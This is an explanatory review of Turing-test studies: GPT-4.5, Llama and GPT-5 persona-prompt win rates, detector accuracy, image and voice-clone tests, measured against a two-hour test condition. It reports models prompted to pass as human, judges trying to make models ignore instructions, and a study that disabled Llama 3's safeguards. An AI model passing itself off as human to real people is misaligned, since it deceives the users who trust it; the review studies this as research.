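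The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. These were their win rates over 1,023 games:

| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
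| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. This rule is generous because a small experiment can miss a real difference. With the persona prompt, Llama won 49 of its 108 games against students. If a machine's true win rate were 40%, an experiment of that size would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting that it was below 50%, so these games don't show that Llama was as convincing as a real student. GPT-4.5's result is much stronger because it won significantly more than half its games in both groups.

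Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they had noticed no difference, they would have picked it about half the time, so they evidently noticed something and drew the wrong conclusion from it. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each partner with their own idea of a human, and that GPT-4.5 fitted this idea better than many real people did. The judges got no feedback between rounds, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes. A judge who had seen the answers to earlier rounds might do much better.

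### The persona prompt

The basic prompt told each model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also included the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to act like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

This addition doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor Llama did significantly better than ELIZA against the students. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* quotes Jones as saying that models with the right prompts can show "the same tone, directness, humor and fallibility as humans".

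Jones and Bergen reject the objection that the prompt's writers deserve the credit. They argue that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. This seems right, and question 5121 doesn't rule out persona prompts. The prompt does suit short games, though. Playing a shy teenager gives the model a good excuse for brief answers and gaps in knowledge, but over two hours a judge can ask much more about the teenager's life.

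### What the judges asked

Most judges did not ask difficult questions. In 61% of games they made small talk about things like the partner's day or job, and in 50% they asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Question 5121 calls for difficult questions, so its test would probably be harder for the machines even if it lasted five minutes.

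Judges were most accurate when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried to make the model ignore its instructions. Few did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as being in love, so they can easily describe them.

The judges mostly cited writing style and the flow of the conversation as reasons for their choices. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a partner to be human was that the partner didn't know something. This is consistent with the worry that a machine can fail the test by knowing facts that most people don't, such as the population of Norway.

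The students were better judges than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they shared more with the human participants. They could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Organisers could make a two-hour test harder for the machine by recruiting judges and human participants from the same town or profession. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 over a classmate as the human in 69% of games.

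### Fifteen-minute games

For the third experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games of exactly fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 56%. ELIZA won 17%.

GPT-5 played 150 games, so the margin of error on its win rate is about eight percentage points either way if the games were independent. GPT-5 is therefore unlikely to have been less convincing than a typical participant in games of this length. The same calculation gives a range of 48% to 64% for Llama's win rate.

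The extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific workers, Llama's win rate was 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the 15-minute games, though the drop could easily be chance. If the drop were real and happened again each time the length tripled, Llama would win about 38% of two-hour games. That would clearly fail a 50% standard, but Llama would still fool more than a third of its judges, and question 5121 has no pass mark.

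Conversations in these fifteen-minute games had a median of 22 messages. A two-hour test is eight times as long, so at the same pace each conversation would have about 176 messages, or more if the judge spent two hours with each partner separately.

### Live tests that machines failed

Other live tests had the opposite result. Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests of older language models, in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a September 2025 preprint by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports a test in which judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 through a mobile app. The judges identified the machine every time, in conversations of one to 20 exchanges.

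Several differences could explain this. GPT-3.5 is much older than GPT-5, and it sometimes refused a question and said it was an AI. The human participants typed on phones, and the model's replies differed from theirs in length and timing, even though the researchers had limited the length and added delays. The judges also chose the topics and tried to expose the machine.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a version with Llama 3 after disabling its safeguards. In 188 trials with 28 people, the judges no longer had a perfect record in conversations of up to eight exchanges, but they did better as the conversations got longer. The model and its safeguards changed together, so this doesn't show which mattered more. Jones and Bergen's comparison is easier to interpret because they gave the same model different prompts, and it won twice as often with the better one. Prompts and refusals therefore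 probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies.

### Whether longer conversations help the judge

People often cite an older experiment as a reason to expect machines to fail long tests. In *X-TURING*, Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024) gave GPT-4 a real person's chat history and told it to imitate that person. Volunteers then read one conversation with the person and one with GPT-4, and tried to tell which was which. They failed 51.9% of the time when the conversations had three turns and 38.9% of the time when they had ten.

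The figure fell to 13.3% at 110 turns, but GPT-4 wrote the first 100 of those turns by itself, playing both sides. A person joined only for the last ten, which were the ones the volunteers judged. The model may have drifted out of character because it was reading so much of its own writing. A human partner would keep supplying new material, though a hostile judge would also keep looking for mistakes.

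The other evidence on conversation length is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues had people read conversations of up to 48 messages, AI-written conversations passed for human slightly less often as they got longer. In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. These findings leave a wide range of possible results at two hours. They show only that judges still did poorly with three times as long to talk, and that X-Turing's steep decline came from models now several generations old.

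### What still gives the text away

Software can still find differences that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to pick the human in each of 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. The original judges had been right in 55% of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, in 89%.

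The persona prompt made models harder for both Opus and human judges to identify. Opus's accuracy fell from 96% against models without a persona to 59% against models with one, while the human judges' fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. It detects statistical patterns in language models' word choice, which a persona apparently doesn't remove. It did badly against ELIZA, which isn't a language model, while Opus identified ELIZA as a machine every time.

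Unlike the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, question 5121 doesn't forbid judges from using an AI-text detector. With GPTZero's help, a judge in the five-minute games could have limited the machines to winning roughly one game in ten. However, GPTZero was newer than the models it detected, so it might do worse against current ones.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found a similar gap between how well people and software detect AI-written short answers. People and models answered questions about stories involving, for example, irony and deception, and more than 3,800 other people tried to tell their answers apart. These judges found GPT-5's answers harder to recognise than GPT-4's. But a simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation identified the source correctly 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5.

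The oddities that remained in GPT-5's answers were mostly dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors. Sempere expected harmless oddities like these to outlast any real difference in ability. A developer who wanted to pass the test could probably remove many of them.

### Pictures

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether machines respond to images as people do. They collected answers from people and AI systems on six tasks, three of them mainly visual, and showed the answers to 1,916 human judges. The judges usually saw a single answer and had to decide whether a person or a machine had given it.

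The most relevant task was writing a caption for a photograph. Judges correctly identified 67% of the human captions but only 46% of the machine ones, so most machine captions passed for human. The machines did somewhat worse at naming three objects in an image, where judges correctly identified 63% of the machine answers and 53% of the human ones. Guessing would identify 50% of each.

These results show that a machine can say something human-sounding about a picture. They are weak evidence of how it would do in a conversation, because nobody could ask a follow-up question. A judge in the two-hour test could ask what is funny about a photograph, and then why the partner finds it funny. In one example from the study, GPT-4 described an image accurately but missed what made it striking, though newer models may well do better.

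None of the six tasks required the machine to produce a picture. For single portraits, the technology seems good enough. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which people took AI-generated faces for human more often than photographs of real faces. Those studies did not examine whether AI can produce several pictures of the same place, such as the five pictures of one kitchen that a judge might ask for.

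### Voices

Short recordings of AI voices are already hard to recognise as artificial. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and played 300 listeners real and cloned clips that averaged about five seconds. The listeners recognised 61% of the clones as artificial and 67% of the real voices as real. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, which is a disadvantage for a machine that has to send voice messages for two hours.

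Lavan and colleagues found that voice clones could sound as real as human voices. However, they had removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings and chosen human recordings without stutters or hesitations. This made the comparison fair for their purpose but took away clues that a judge would have in an ordinary voice message.

Machines did much worse in spoken conversation. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded people talking to nine systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. Online listeners then judged whether the second speaker was human. No system passed more than 31% of the time, while real people passed 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The researchers had discarded recordings in which a system said it was an AI, so the systems' true pass rates were probably lower.

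The systems' memory and logic were close to human level in these short exchanges. Their flat rhythm, weak emotion, formal phrasing and excessive praise revealed that they were machines. One responded to a plan to spend five days in Korea as if it were a brilliant idea.

Question 5121 is easier than this in one respect, because the system sends audio files instead of speaking live. It could write its reply, turn it into speech with a cloned voice, and send the best of several versions. Li and colleagues tested something similar by having speech software read out prepared dialogues. These recordings fooled listeners more often than most of the conversational systems did, but listeners still recognised about 64% of them as artificial. The study's data run only to September 2025, and voice systems have had more than a year to improve since.

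### How the tests compare with the condition

Apart from the test's length, the largest unknown is how well expert judges would do. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate. That is weak evidence about experts, since people can rate their own knowledge highly without having studied how models fail. Zhang and colleagues also gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who were better than other judges at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones. In the speech study, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Expertise therefore probably helps, but the experts in Zhang's study only read answers and could not use their knowledge to choose questions.

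Jones and Bergen leave several changes to future work: tests of an hour or more, judges who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. Zhang and colleagues gave feedback to people who read or viewed answers, and it made no significant difference. Feedback might matter more in a live game, where a judge can use it to change the questions as well as the verdict.

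A limited search found no live test that lasted an hour or more, and none with expert judges. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats of four, then asked everyone, including the models, to say who was human. The participants sometimes mistook models for people.

The tests also lag behind model releases. GPT-5 was the newest system in Jones and Bergen's games. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 served only as judges in the study of the games' transcripts.

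| Test | Length | Media | Judges and their task | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 5121 | Two hours | Text, images, audio files | Told to ask difficult questions; expertise open | Number and expertise open | No pass mark |
| Jones and Bergen, first two experiments | Up to 5 minutes | Text | Students and online workers; pick the human | One person, live | GPT-4.5 won 73%, Llama 56% |
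| Jones and Bergen, third experiment | 15 minutes | Text | Online workers; pick the human | One person, live | GPT-5 won 59%, Llama 56% |
| Zhang and colleagues, live test | 1 to 20 exchanges | Text | Participants; question both partners | One person, live | Judges always caught GPT-3.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, captions | One caption | Text about an image | Mostly laypeople; read one answer | Captions by people | 54% of AI captions passed |
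| Wu and colleagues | 3 or 10 turns | Text | Volunteers; read two conversations | The person whom the model imitated | GPT-4 passed 51.9%, then 38.9% |
| Di Maio and colleagues | 3 minutes | Text | People and models; identify the humans in a group | People in the same chats | Models sometimes passed |
| Barrington and colleagues | About 5 seconds | Recorded speech | Online listeners; real or AI | Clips of real speakers | 39% of clones passed |
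| Li and colleagues | Usually 20 to 60 seconds | Recorded speech | Online listeners; human or machine | Recorded human conversations | No system passed more than 31% |
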